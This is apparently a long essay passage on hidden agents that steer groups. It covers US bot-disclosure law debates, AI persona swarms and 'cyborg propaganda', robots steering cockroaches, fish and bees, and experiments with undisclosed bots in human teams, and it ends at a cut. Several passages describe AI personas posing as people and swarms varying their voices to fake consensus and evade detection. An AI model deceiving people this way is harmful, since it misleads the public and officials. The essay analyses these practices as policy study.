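Police forces have outside supervision, and societies have long let officers pose as criminals or children to catch people who would otherwise escape. In April 2025, 404 Media and Wired reported that police departments near the US–Mexico border were paying for Overwatch, a Massive Blue system that uses AI personas to talk to suspects online. Its intended targets included "college protesters" and political activists as well as drug and human traffickers. The reporters found no arrests resulting from its use.

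The case for concealment is close to its strongest when police are investigating a suspected trafficker. An announcement would end the investigation, and if the police bring charges, the defence can learn about the persona in court, which serves part of the purpose of a debriefing. A protest group is very different because its members may not be suspected of any crime and, if no trial follows, may never learn who was in their chat. A human officer can also keep up only a few identities at once, whereas software could add a dozen members to a small group, all of whom seem to agree with one another.

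## The view that rules should target conduct and coordination

People who want rules to target conduct think that being artificial is the wrong thing to regulate. A dozen police officers who joined a protest group's chat under false names and all argued for the same plan would mislead its members much as a dozen AI personas would. Supporters of this view would therefore forbid posing as a crowd or inventing a life story, whether a person or a program does it, and would not restrict an artificial agent that does neither. They also argue that compulsory labels restrict human speech.

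### Compulsory labels and anonymous speech

In 2018 California's legislature considered a bill, S.B. 1001, that would have made it unlawful to use a social bot to talk to people online without disclosing that it was not a person. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, opposed the bill because it covered all social bots, regardless of their purpose. A bot's words are often a person's words put through a program, so a rule about bots also restricts people. EFF's examples of such expression included poetry bots and bots that satirize people who can't resist arguing, even with a machine.

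*Regulating Bot Speech* (Lamo and Calo, 2019) examines how a general labelling law would fare under the US First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as its power to silence it. To require a label, the government needs a good enough reason and a rule that closely fits that reason. Labels are easiest to justify in advertising, where regulators already make celebrities disclose when a company pays them to recommend a product. A label on election campaigning could probably be justified too.

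Requiring bots to be labeled is much harder to justify in art. Lamo and Calo mention @MagicRealismBot, a Twitter account that posted ideas for magical stories and might or might not have been automated. If readers' uncertainty is part of the work, a label spoils it, and the need to protect voters doesn't justify that. A law covering all bots would therefore need a separate justification for each kind of use.

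Enforcement could also reveal the identities of people who have broken no law. Lamo and Calo imagine an account that keeps posting the same criticism of a local politician in reply to his followers. The politician is up for re-election, and he reports the account to a prosecutor as a bot. The prosecutor can check this only by tracing whoever is behind the account. If it is a human critic, he has to come forward and prove that he is human, and he has no official way to do so without revealing who he is. The US Supreme Court protected anonymous speech in 1960, when it struck down a local law that required handbills to carry a name and address, because persecuted groups have sometimes had to criticise their rulers "either anonymously or not at all".

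The original California bill could have let people silence an opponent by falsely reporting her as a bot. It gave platforms 72 hours after a report to decide whether to label or remove a suspected bot. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation, compares this to American copyright law, under which platforms often take down whatever someone complains about because that is safer than investigating. Honest mistakes would also have been common. For example, someone who dictates her posts because of a disability produces unusual keyboard activity, which a platform might mistake for automation.

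These objections are strongest against the bill's original design, which legislators largely fixed. They dropped the 72-hour rule and limited the law to bots that secretly try to influence a sale or a vote, and EFF welcomed the result as "a crucial victory". John Frank Weaver, replying to EFF in *Everything Is Not Terminator* (2018), agreed that some drafts were flawed but denied that every law on bot speech would be unconstitutional. The politician's critic could also stay anonymous if the law let him prove he was human through a personhood credential or a trusted third party. Lamo and Calo suggest something similar, but warn that a prosecutor would not have to accept such proof unless the law said so. They also expected that proving one is human would become harder. In 2019 an accused person could do so just by holding a conversation, but that is no longer convincing evidence.

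California considered universal disclosure again in 2025 in a bill called AB 410, and EFF repeated its objection. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for legislators, *AB 410* (2025), responded that language models had changed the argument, because a programmer who writes a chatbot's replies is speaking through it, but nobody chooses a language model's words in the same way. The analysis added that courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements, and that the bill would let a bot discuss any subject as long as it disclosed that it was a bot.

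This is a good answer for an agent that chats with strangers unsupervised, but a weaker one for an agent whose operator tells it exactly what to argue. The committee accepted that some bots might be tied closely enough to a person's message to raise free-speech problems. To protect human speech, the bill's author agreed to exempt bots with some human oversight. That exemption might also have covered the Zurich researchers' accounts, one of the best-known cases of hidden AI on a forum, because the researchers reviewed the accounts' comments.

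### Many voices with one operator

EFF saw the harm of election bots as "the use of bots to manufacture consensus", and did not think that mistaking a bot for a human was harmful enough to justify a law. Schroeder and colleagues also base their case on manufactured consensus in a January 2026 article in *Science*. They worry about swarms, which are sets of AI agents that keep lasting identities, work toward a shared goal while varying what they say, and adapt to people's reactions with little human oversight. Older bot networks could often be detected because they repeated one message. A swarm can give each account its own voice and place accounts in communities that normally disagree, so that an idea seems to have support on all sides.

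The damage is partly statistical. A crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's because people who judge independently make different mistakes, which tend to cancel out. If one operator supplies many of the judgements, they repeat that operator's mistakes.

Suppose a reader thinks the odds are 10 to 1 against a claim that a new bypass would make her town safer. Each person who independently supports the claim multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.5. Ten such people multiply them by about 58 (1.5¹⁰), bringing them to nearly 6 to 1 in favour, a probability of about 85%.

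But suppose six of the ten accounts share an operator. Those six count as one voice, leaving five independent voices. The correct factor is then 1.5 to the fifth power, about 7.6, and the probability should be only about 43%. The reader is confident of something she should consider slightly more likely to be false than true. If the operator would have praised the bypass whatever the facts were, its voice provides no evidence, and the factor falls to 1.5 to the fourth power, about 5.

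The calculation is the same whether the six accounts are people or software. Six employees of a public relations firm, all posting what their manager told them to, would cause the same error. Six AI agents would not cause it if each spoke for a different person who had thought about the bypass separately.

Officials can face the same problem. In 2025 Southern California's air-quality agency received more than 20,000 comments opposing a plan to phase out gas-powered appliances. A public affairs consultant had sent them through an AI-powered advocacy platform. Items on the agency's agenda usually attract only a handful of comments, and insiders thought these had almost certainly influenced the board, which rejected the plan. When staff contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, at least three said they had not written a comment.

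The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026) describes this case and proposes amendments to a bill that responded to it. The amendments would make it unlawful to falsely represent that a real person had contacted the government, while protecting people's right to use AI to write their own comments. This rule targets conduct, so it would also apply to a consultant who forged the letters by hand, but not to a resident who asked a model to help her explain her opinion.

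People's opinions are never completely independent. Neighbours read the same newspaper, and unions ask their members to write to politicians. But a politician who receives 500 copies of a union's letter can see that the union organised them and take that into account. This view therefore concentrates on concealed coordination rather than all coordination.

### Remedies aimed at coordination

Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to look continuously for groups of accounts whose behaviour is too closely linked to be a coincidence, with public audits of how well this works. This way, nobody has to decide which opinions are true. Platforms would have to disclose promptly when they flagged an account, and would need a process for correcting cases where they mistook a human for an artificial agent. Users could turn on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Researchers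 would test the detectors on simulated swarms, since real operators will change their methods.

Other proposals would make fake crowds more expensive to run. A small subscription fee costs one person very little but adds up for someone running thousands of accounts. Platforms could verify that users are real but still let them post anonymously, because real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, as Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge. Platforms could also refuse to pay for content that swarms spread, and give fake likes less weight when they rank posts.

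Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will do enough voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. They suggest that app stores and advertising markets could drop platforms that don't comply. Calo and Lamo had earlier suggested in a BuzzFeed News opinion piece that governments might do better to hold platforms accountable than to demand labels from every bot. For campaigns that cross borders, Schroeder and colleagues propose an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies that would publish verified reports of incidents for regulators to act on.

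Schroeder and colleagues' riskiest proposal is to use defensive AI agents against swarms. A government could use such agents to drown out its critics, so the researchers would allow them only against verified manipulation, with independent oversight and clear labels. Supporters of conduct rules can therefore still want labels in some cases.

### Real people posting an operator's words

In *Puppets or partners?*, Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues (2026) describe a kind of campaign that a rule about bots would miss. For example, a political app could alert 5,000 supporters that their side is losing the argument over a tax bill. Each supporter opens the app, finds a post that an AI system has written to suit her background and usual tone, and publishes it on her own account with two taps. Within minutes the topic is trending, and thousands of people seem to have spontaneously decided to speak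 up.

In what Kunst and colleagues call "cyborg propaganda", one organiser chooses the message and when it goes out, but the audience doesn't know this. Every account belongs to a real person who approved the post, so Walsh's red flag law would have nothing to label, and checking that users are human wouldn't help either.

Companies already sell much of the necessary technology. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation of LogiVote, a platform that writes a different comment for each user to post and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. For some other products they rely on promotional material, which shows what a company offers but not what its customers have achieved. They accept that researchers disagree about how well influence campaigns persuade people. They argue that AI frees organisers from having to choose between mass-producing identical posts, which are easy to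 spot, and paying people to write different ones.

The 5,000 supporters differ somewhat from the six accounts in the bypass example, because many of them presumably do oppose the tax bill. A reader who concludes that many people oppose it may therefore be right, but she would be wrong to think that each supporter worked out the argument alone or cared enough to write about it unprompted.

There is a reasonable case for such apps. Local activists with no money for advertising could combine their efforts, as workers do in a union, and people who write badly could express their opinions as well as a professional lobbyist does. Dissidents might be safer if thousands of them posted at once. Kunst and colleagues accept this argument only if poor groups can use the technology on roughly the same terms as rich ones, participants can see who is behind the instructions and who pays, users can really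 change the text, and the organiser is publicly accountable. They think today's commercial platforms meet none of these conditions.

The main proposal is to regulate the company behind the app, not its users. A platform would have to register much as a political campaign committee does, and disclose its funding and aims, if it met three conditions: it writes or selects what users post, it centrally directs the timing and targeting, and a political actor pays it to do so. A tool that only schedules posts written by volunteers would be exempt. This avoids much of the conflict with anonymous speech, because no individual user has to identify herself. The payment condition looks like a weak point, though. A party that built its own app might not be paying anyone for the service, and AI coding tools have made such apps cheap to build.

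### Is a label the better first step?

Supporters of universal disclosure reply that coordination is very hard to prove. When a government announces an unpopular tax, thousands of people may post similar complaints within an hour without anyone organising them. Schroeder and colleagues concede that it is difficult to tell a swarm from a real grassroots movement, and that operators could train swarms to imitate such a movement. Conduct rules therefore also risk false accusations. They may threaten anonymity more than a label law does, since an investigator who suspects coordination has to find out who is behind many accounts instead of one.

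A labelling rule, by contrast, requires operators to disclose a single fact they already know. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, which supported California's AB 410, called disclosure "a simple first step", according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 410* (2025). Microsoft also supported the bill, and the Assembly passed it 77 to 2. CalMatters' *AB 410* (2025) reports that it was stuck in committee by the end of August.

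Labels could also do more against synthetic consensus than their critics suggest. If the operator's six accounts in the bypass example were labelled, the reader might ignore them and count only the four humans, without needing to know that the six had the same operator. She would then multiply the odds by about 5, which is much closer to the true factor of 7.6 than the 58 she would get by counting all ten accounts.

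Lamo and Calo argue that much of the harm comes from numbers that nobody checks account by account. Labelled bots can still inflate a politician's follower count, make a topic trend, or flood a hashtag until people can't use it for conversation. Platforms could leave labelled accounts out of their totals, but a law requiring only labels would not make them do so.

The bigger problem is that someone who sets out to fake a crowd will not label it. The Knight essay makes this point about foreign operators beyond the reach of American law. A disclosure law is more useful against operators within reach, because a prosecutor who can show that they ran unlabelled bots doesn't also have to prove that the bots were working together. But the law would give the prosecutor no case against a firm that paid people to do the same thing, or against the organiser of a cyborg campaign.

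A legislature could adopt both disclosure rules and conduct rules, and Lamo and Calo do not oppose every disclosure requirement. The remaining disagreement is over a lone hidden agent that argues honestly, does not invent a past for itself and is not part of a larger campaign. A universal disclosure rule would forbid such an agent, while conduct rules would allow it except on a forum that had chosen to keep such agents out.

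## How robots steer groups of animals

Much of the dispute over hidden agents matters only if a few of them can change what a whole group does. Animal experiments are a good way to test this because researchers can program the hidden member, give the group the same choice dozens of times and count how many animals end up in each place.

### Four robots among twelve cockroaches

Halloy and colleagues ran their experiment in a circular arena one metre across. Two plastic discs, each 15 cm wide, hung 3 cm above the floor as shelters. Red film dimmed the light underneath to about 100 lux for a light shelter, which had one layer, and about 75 lux for a dark one, which had two. Each three-hour trial used either 16 cockroaches or 12 cockroaches and 4 robots.

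The robots needed to smell like cockroaches, although they did not look like them and each took up about twice as much floor space as a cockroach. The team extracted the waxy chemicals that cockroaches use to recognise one another and soaked the robots' paper covers in them, matching the concentration on a live insect.

To test the scent, the researchers let one robot roam among ten cockroaches. When cockroaches met, they stayed in contact with each other for 9.5 seconds on average, with a scented robot for 7.5 seconds, and with an unscented robot for only 2.5 seconds. The difference between the first two times was not statistically significant. The cockroaches also stayed apart from the unscented robot, and its presence kept them from forming clusters.

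In the first main experiment, both shelters were dark and the robots preferred darkness, as cockroaches do. The mixed groups clearly chose one shelter in 28 of 30 trials, and on average 75% of the cockroaches and 85% of the robots gathered there. Groups of cockroaches alone chose one in 20 of 30 trials.

The second experiment offered one dark shelter and one light one. Without robots, 22 of 30 groups made a choice, and 73% of those took the dark shelter. The researchers then swapped two numbers in the robots' program so that the robots preferred the light shelter. Among the groups that made a choice, 61% of the mixed groups took the light shelter, compared with 27% of those without robots. Fewer than 25 groups of each kind made a choice, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the shift was statistically significant.

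In the other 39%, the cockroaches drew the robots into the dark shelter, so the robots responded to the cockroaches as well as influencing them.

### Why a few robots can tip the choice

A cockroach's preference for dark shelters affects how long it stays in one, but doesn't make it more likely to enter. A lone cockroach leaves a dark shelter at about 77% of the rate at which it leaves a light one. The presence of other cockroaches has a much larger effect. In a light shelter, a lone cockroach stayed for about 15 seconds on average, but each stayed for about two minutes when there were four and more than five minutes when there were six.

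Halloy and colleagues put this into equations. For the cockroaches in one shelter:

dx/dt = R·xₑ − Q·x

R = μ[1 − (x + ωr)/S]

Q = θ / {1 + ρ[(x + βr)/S]ⁿ}

Here x is the number of cockroaches in the shelter, r is the number of robots there, and xₑ is the number of cockroaches outside both shelters. R is the rate at which each cockroach outside enters, and Q is the rate at which each one inside leaves. The first equation gives the change in x per second as arrivals minus departures.

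The robots follow equations of the same form, with their own values marked by a subscript r:

dr/dt = Rᵣ·rₑ − Qᵣ·r

Rᵣ = μᵣ[1 − (x + ωr)/S]

Qᵣ = θᵣ / {1 + ρᵣ[(γx + δr)/S]ⁿ}

The number of robots outside is rₑ. The exponent n could differ between cockroaches and robots, but it was 2 for both. The other values, which come mostly from measurements, were:

| Symbol | Meaning | Cockroaches | Robots preferring light |
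|---|---|---|---|
| μ, μᵣ | Rate of entering an empty shelter, per second | 0.0027 | 0.0094 |
| θ, θᵣ (dark) | Maximum rate of leaving the dark shelter, per second | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| θ, θᵣ (light) | Maximum rate of leaving the light shelter, per second | 0.544 | 0.015 |
| ρ, ρᵣ | Strength of the effect of company | 4193 | 610 |

S is the number of cockroaches that fit in a shelter, about 30, and ω is the space a robot takes up, equal to that of two cockroaches. R therefore falls as the shelter fills. The remaining symbols describe how much one individual influences another's decision to leave. β is the influence of a robot on a cockroach, γ that of a cockroach on a robot, and δ that of one robot on another. All three were 1, in β's case because the scent made a robot about as attractive as a cockroach.

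The positive feedback comes from Q, the leaving rate. Each new occupant makes the denominator larger, so those already there leave more slowly. Because n is 2, doubling the number of occupants cuts the rate to roughly a quarter.

Suppose that three cockroaches are in each shelter and six are wandering outside. Without robots, each cockroach in the light shelter leaves at a rate of 0.544 / [1 + 4193 × (3/30)²], or 0.0127 per second, which means an average stay of 79 seconds. If four robots are also there, the 3 in that formula becomes 7. The rate drops to 0.0024 per second, and the average stay rises to about seven minutes. At that moment, the equations give these flows of cockroaches per minute:

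| Shelter | Arriving | Leaving | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, 3 cockroaches | 0.87 | 1.84 | −0.97 |
| Light, 3 cockroaches | 0.87 | 2.28 | −1.41 |
| Light, 3 cockroaches and 4 robots | 0.62 | 0.43 | +0.19 |

Without robots, both clusters shrink, but the one in the light shelter shrinks faster, which gives the dark shelter an advantage. With four robots in the light shelter, the cluster there grows while the dark shelter's shrinks. The robots take up space, so fewer cockroaches arrive, but the cockroaches there stay longer, which has a much larger effect. Each newcomer then makes the others stay longer still.

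With these values, the equations have two stable outcomes for the mixed group. In one, about seven of the twelve cockroaches rest in the light shelter with the robots. In the other, about eight rest in the dark shelter with most of the robots. The remaining cockroaches wander. Which outcome a group reaches depends largely on chance encounters early on, and the robots change the probability of each outcome.

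The same arithmetic explains how cockroaches could keep robots in the dark shelter even when the robots were programmed to prefer light. A robot alone there leaves after about 42 seconds on average, but with nine cockroaches it stays for almost half an hour. Its presence then helps to keep the cockroaches there too.

The model predicted the robots' effect well. Of the mixed groups that made a choice, 60% chose the light shelter in simulations and 61% did in the experiment. The model did less well for groups of cockroaches without robots, predicting that 89% would choose the dark shelter when 73% did.

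### A minority of living cockroaches can do the same

The equations do not depend on the unusual members being machines. Calvo Martín, Eeckhout and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus driven by a minority in heterogenous groups of the cockroach*, tested this with young cockroaches, which normally like the smell of peanut butter. The researchers gave some of the cockroaches electric shocks in a scented shelter until they lost the preference, then offered groups of ten a choice between a scented shelter and an unscented one.

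When all ten cockroaches had been through the shocks, 37% of groups settled in the scented shelter. This rose to 64% when four of the ten still liked the smell, and to 80% when all ten did. Four living cockroaches therefore raised the share by 27 percentage points, close to the 34-point shift produced by four robots. The robots' task was harder in one respect, because the cockroaches grouped with them preferred the other shelter, while the shocked cockroaches had no clear preference.

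The feedback that lets a minority steer a group usually helps cockroaches. According to *Group Living Enhances Individual Resources Discrimination*, fewer than 22% of lone cockroaches were under a shelter after three hours, compared with more than 70% of those in groups. Cockroaches in groups were also better at settling in the darker shelter.

A settled group may stay in a place even after conditions there get worse. *Emergence and retention of a collective memory in cockroaches* reports experiments in which researchers let cockroaches settle and then swapped the lighting, so that the dark shelter became the light one. Large clusters tended to stay where they were, but small clusters and lone insects did not. Robots therefore probably have the most influence before a group has settled.

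### Robots and virtual fish as leaders

In *Consensus Decision Making by Fish* (2008), Sumpter, Krause and colleagues presented fish with replica leaders that differed slightly in appearance. Larger groups were better at telling the replicas apart, but fish occasionally copied one another's wrong choices. A simple quorum rule, under which a fish responds strongly once enough others have made the same choice, was enough to explain both results.

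Leading fish around a tank is harder than getting cockroaches to rest together, because a swimming fish can change course at any moment. In *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior*, Hocke, Gerken and colleagues (2026) tried to lead one live guppy at a time to a series of goals. They used a wheeled robot under the tank to move a 3D-printed guppy with a magnet.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train four control programs, each on a different simulated guppy. They then tested each program with live fish in 18 trials of 15 minutes each. Three of the four programs led live fish to fewer goals than they did simulated fish.

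One program had trained with a simulated fish that always followed, so it learned to swim straight to the goal and wait. Reaching a goal took about 15 seconds on average in simulation but 52 seconds with live guppies. The program whose results changed least between simulation and live guppies had trained with a neural network based on recordings of real guppies. It learned to approach the fish while keeping a moderate distance.

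Even the best simulation did not capture how much live guppies differ from one another. Some followed the robot closely, while others kept their distance or stayed still for long periods. A robot that one fish accepts as a leader may therefore have little effect on another. The number of goals reached per minute also fell during a trial, by about 2.6% each minute.

In *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Closed-loop Guidance of Fish Schools*, Shibayama and Kawashima (2026) tried to draw schools of rummy-nose tetras toward one end of a tank using virtual fish on a screen behind it. The target end switched about every 108 seconds. A camera tracked the live fish, and a program set the virtual fish's next move every 1.2 seconds.

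An earlier method rewarded the program whenever the school was near the target. This reward could be misleading, because tetras explore and might have swum there anyway. Shibayama and Kawashima instead rewarded the virtual fish for staying close to the school and for moving toward the target, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. In the live trials, the virtual fish moved ahead of the school and went back if it got too far in front.

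The program influenced the fish only mildly. With three live fish in a tank 39 cm long, the centre of the school was on average about 3 cm from the middle of the tank, towards the target end. The shift was about 2 cm with five fish and just over 1 cm with eight. Each condition had only four trials, but the drop between five and eight fish was statistically significant.

Image size and background also mattered. Virtual fish 1.5 times life size worked well against a white background, but the researchers detected no guidance when the images were 0.6 times life size or the background was black. The advantage of large images is consistent with *Guppies Prefer to Follow Large (Robot) Leaders Irrespective of Own Size*.

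Two or three virtual fish moving independently guided the school no better than four in a fixed formation, possibly because the separate leaders compete. *The geometry of decision-making in individuals and collectives* reports that zebrafish swam between two virtual fish when these were close together, but suddenly chose one of them once the gap became wide enough.

### Chicks that follow and bees that cluster

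Chicks can come to accept a robot through imprinting, the process by which a newly hatched bird learns what to follow. Engineers in Lausanne built PoulBot, a tracked robot about the size of a hen that carried a coloured pattern and made calling sounds. After imprinting sessions, an expert watched recordings of 212 chicks and judged that 126 of them (59%) had accepted the robot, because they stayed close and followed it. Chicks that had not been through the sessions mostly stayed at the edge of the arena.

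Robots can steer honeybees without resembling them. *Social Integrating Robots Suggest Mitigation Strategies for Ecosystem Decay* describes devices that are fixed in the arena floor and influence young bees by warming the area around them. A bee that bumps into another bee stops for about one second at 28°C but for about 25 seconds at 36°C, so bees gather in warm places much as cockroaches gather in occupied shelters. The devices can also vibrate, which makes bees stop for longer, or blow air, which shortens their stay. They steer the group by changing its surroundings, so they are hidden agents only in a loose sense.

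*Robots mediating interactions between animals for interspecies collective behaviors* (2019) reports an experiment, also involving Halloy, that linked bees in Graz with zebrafish in Lausanne. The bees could gather around either of two heated robots, and the fish could swim either way around a ring-shaped tank. Akst explained in *The Scientist* that the bee robots gave off more heat as more bees gathered, and the fish robot followed the direction most of the fish were swimming. The robots in the two cities also exchanged information about their animals, so a majority forming in one city could affect the choice in the other.

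The link changed how both species behaved. Frank Bonnet, one of the engineers, told New Atlas that the bees became a little more restless and less likely to cluster, while the fish grouped together more than usual. Simon Garnier, a biologist who was not involved, told Akst that the work was a proof of concept and that its applications remained to be seen.

### Welfare, purpose and ecological effect

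Animals cannot understand a disclosure or consent to being steered, so the ethical questions are about their welfare, the purpose of steering them, and the effects on other species around them.

Accepting a robot can itself harm an animal. In *Animal-to-robot social attachment*, chicks that had become attached to a robot made many distress calls when researchers separated them from it, even when another chick was with them. Chicks in a comparison group, which had followed the robot's daily routine of feeding and resting less closely, called only when separated from the other chick. A robot can also injure animals directly. PoulBot's builders fitted a bumper because a chick's toes could get stuck in the robot's tracks, and they programmed the robot to back away if it tilted, in case it was climbing over a sleeping chick.

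Robots can also spare animals harm. *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* recommends them for tests in which one mouse might attack another, since a robot could replace the mouse at risk. Similarly, in the cockroach experiments, Calvo Martín and colleagues used electric shocks to change living cockroaches' preferences, while Halloy and colleagues only had to edit their robots' program.

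In *Social Integrating Robots Suggest Mitigation Strategies for Ecosystem Decay*, the bee researchers limit themselves to signals that animals regularly meet in nature, at natural strengths and with no known harmful side effects. They rule out robots that imitate predators, and anything that would cause more stress than the animals' normal lives do.

These limits apply to the signal a robot uses but not to where it leads the animals. Cockroach scent is natural and does not alarm cockroaches, but a pest-control company could use scented robots to lure them to poison, just as someone else could use the robots to lead them to a safe shelter. Whether the steering is acceptable depends on its purpose and on how much weight one gives to cockroaches' interests.

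So far, robots have mostly been used to steer animals for research. *Cognition spaces* (2026) describes mixed groups as "living laboratories", because scientists can change how the robots behave and observe the effect on the group. That is a good reason to use them, particularly when the experiment only leaves the animals with a slightly brighter shelter for three hours. Proposals for use outside the laboratory have more at stake. EPFL's *Robots enable bees and fish to talk to each other* suggests encouraging birds to avoid airports and directing pollinators toward organic crops and away from crops with pesticides. Both would probably benefit the animals being steered.

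Robots that steer one species could still affect others. If robots drew honeybees away from a sprayed field, wild plants nearby might lose pollinators, and insects already living near the organic crops might face more competition for food. The bee researchers want to work with keystone species, which interact with many others, because changing their behaviour has the greatest effect on an ecosystem, but a mistake with such a species could also do the most damage. The researchers accept that they must be able to predict a robot's effects before using it in the wild, and an experiment in which animals choose between two ends of a small arena isn't enough to predict them.

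Animals cannot be told that a robot is steering them, but disclosure is still owed to the people whom the steering affects, such as those who live or work nearby. *The Dawning of the Ethics of Environmental Robots* points out that robots observing wildlife may also record people, and that a hacker could misuse the information. A farmer would also want to know if someone was leading bees away from his orchard.

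### What the cockroaches can and cannot tell us about people

The cockroach experiment shows that a minority can reverse a group's usual choice without giving orders, making arguments or being cleverer than the others. The effect requires group members who stay with an option longer when others have chosen it, and an agent they treat as one of the group. Where people behave this way, hidden agents could in principle change their choices too, and would probably have the most influence before opinion had settled.

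Calvo Martín and colleagues suggest that the mechanisms are universal enough for such effects to be common in social systems. It is plausible that such effects can occur, but the equations don't show how strongly people respond. They produce two stable outcomes only when company has a large enough effect on how long each member stays. If that effect were small, four robots would change the result only slightly. The fish experiments give reason for caution, since the virtual leaders' influence was weak and became weaker as the school grew.

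There is also no reason to expect one hidden agent for every three people to have the effect that four robots had on twelve cockroaches. The cockroaches had two options and could not discuss them. People can ask for reasons, remember who misled them, or leave the group. They may also copy some members much more than others, whereas the model treats all cockroaches alike.

The parameter β, the weight of one robot relative to one cockroach, is perhaps the most useful part of the model for thinking about people. Scent made β about 1 for the cockroaches. For people, β would depend on whether they believed the agent was human and how much they trusted it, and might fall if they learned the agent was artificial.

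Giving the agent less weight would not necessarily remove its influence. If each robot in the worked example counted as only half a cockroach, the light shelter would lose about 0.2 cockroaches per minute and the dark one almost 1, so the robots would still favour the light shelter. Experiments with people are needed to measure how much weight they give to a hidden agent and how readily they copy one another.

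## How hidden agents change groups of people in experiments

In experiments, hidden agents have helped groups solve a puzzle faster, made team members less comfortable speaking up, and changed the words that groups settled on. An operator who can produce one of these effects can't necessarily produce the others. The evidence is thin. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2026) points out that most network research has examined groups made up entirely of people or entirely of artificial agents.

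### Three bots in a colouring game

*Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (Shirado and Christakis, 2017) describes a well-known early experiment that involved no persuasion. The researchers recruited 4,000 people online and assigned them to 230 networks with 20 positions each. Each player controlled one position and could turn it green, orange or purple at any time. The group succeeded when no two linked players had the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours, so they could not tell whether linked players elsewhere shared a colour. Everyone earned a bonus that shrank over time and disappeared after five minutes.

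Thirty networks contained only people. In 180 others, the researchers replaced three people with bots without telling the players. Every 1.5 seconds, roughly a human reaction time, each bot switched to the colour least common among its neighbours, unless its current colour was already as good as any other. Some bots always followed this rule, while others picked a colour at random 10% or 30% of the time. The researchers also varied whether the bots had the best-connected, worst-connected or random positions.

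Groups made up only of people solved 20 of their 30 games, with a median time of 232.4 seconds. Groups with bots solved 17 of 20 games when the bots held the best-connected positions and acted randomly 10% of the time. Their median time was 103.1 seconds, 55.6% shorter than that of the groups without bots.

Randomness helps because a group can get stuck even when everyone plays sensibly. Suppose Ann and Ben are neighbours, both are green, and each also has one orange and one purple neighbour. Whatever colour Ann picks, she will match somebody, so she has no reason to change, and neither does Ben. If Ann turns orange at random, she matches Cal, her orange neighbour, instead of Ben. If all of Cal's other neighbours are purple, he can then turn green and resolve the conflict.

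A bot that acts randomly 10% of the time makes a random choice about once every 15 seconds, which gives its neighbours time to respond before the next one. A bot that does so 30% of the time makes one about every five seconds. The 30% bots shortened deadlocks, the conflicts that nobody could resolve by playing sensibly, but created more conflicts overall. Bots with no randomness led to fewer conflicts but longer deadlocks. Only the 10% bots reduced both the number of conflicts and the length of deadlocks, and only in the best-connected positions. A bot there typically had six or more neighbours, while some players had only two, so each of its moves gave more people a reason to change.

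The bots also changed how people played with one another. In groups without bots, people took about 4% of their opportunities to make a move that increased conflicts. When the central bots acted randomly 10% of the time, well-connected people made such moves more often and people at the edges made them less often. Deadlocks became shorter even between people who had no link to a bot. However, players were less satisfied with their neighbours when the bots were more random.

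Of the nine combinations of randomness and position, only this one did significantly better than groups of people alone. With nine comparisons, one could easily look significant by luck, and this result (p = 0.015) would not be significant under the strictest correction for that. There are still good reasons to believe it, because groups without bots also did best when their best-connected players made an occasional bad move, and the bots worked about as well in a follow-up where players knew which positions the bots held.

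Shirado and Christakis also tested groups in which they fixed three central positions to match a correct colouring worked out in advance. These groups were not significantly faster than groups with the slightly random bots, which knew only their neighbours' colours. An agent can therefore help a group reach its goal without knowing the answer. The bots did not favour any particular solution, so they affected how quickly the group found a solution but not which one it found.

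### An AI teammate who encourages or disagrees

Yan and colleagues studied hidden AIs that conversed with people instead of only changing colour. They put 905 people in 572 three-person teams, some of which included one or two of these AIs. Participants did a task alone, discussed it with their team by text for ten minutes, and then did it again alone. Some ranked salvaged items by their usefulness after a crash landing in a freezing wilderness, some considered whether a self-driving car should protect its passenger or several pedestrians, and others made up the plot of a film.

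Each AI teammate checked the chat about every 25 seconds and had a 50% chance of posting. The researchers limited it to three messages in a row and had it write casually, with occasional small mistakes. Supportive AIs encouraged people and looked for agreement. Contrarian AIs questioned assumptions and raised objections, but they were supposed to stay constructive. Participants recognised fewer than a third of their AI teammates as artificial.

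Afterwards, participants answered seven questions about psychological safety, the feeling that one can take risks, raise problems or ask for help without being punished. Raters who did not know which teams contained AIs scored the quality of each discussion. The table gives differences from all-human teams in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores typically vary.

| Team | Psychological safety | Discussion quality |
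|---|---|---|
| Two people, one supportive AI | No significant change | +0.59 |
| Two people, one contrarian AI | −0.67 | −0.86 |
| One person, two supportive AIs | No significant change | No significant change |
| One person, two contrarian AIs | −0.88 | No significant change |

The main text doesn't make clear whether these figures are averages over the three tasks or apply to only one, so the directions of the effects are more reliable than their exact sizes. As a rough guide to scale, the median raw score for psychological safety in the film task was about 40 out of 49 with supportive AIs, 35 with one contrarian AI and 33 with two. Satisfaction with the team did not change significantly in any condition.

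The AIs mostly didn't affect how much people's own work improved after the discussion. The exception was the survival task, in which researchers can compare each person's ranking with an expert's. People who worked with one other person and a contrarian AI improved by 0.85 standard deviations more than people in all-human teams. The contrarian seems to have made people less comfortable while helping them get better answers. Yan and colleagues suggest that disagreement helps with problems that have a demonstrably right answer, as earlier research on human teams had found. Disagreement can't be the whole explanation, because people who worked with two supportive AIs also improved more than those in all-human teams, by 0.62 standard deviations.

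The psychological safety result is more convincing evidence that the AIs changed how people felt, because it comes from the people themselves. Raters scored discussion quality from chat transcripts, and Yan and colleagues do not report removing the AI's messages first. A contrarian AI's gloomy messages could therefore lower a team's score even if they did not change what the people wrote. The AI's less positive wording statistically accounted for part of the drop in discussion quality, but little of the drop in psychological safety.

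The study also had no teams in which a person played the contrarian. A human teammate who objected to everything for ten minutes might have had the same effect. The results show that a hidden agent's manner can affect a team, but not that being artificial made any difference.

### How many committed members can change a convention

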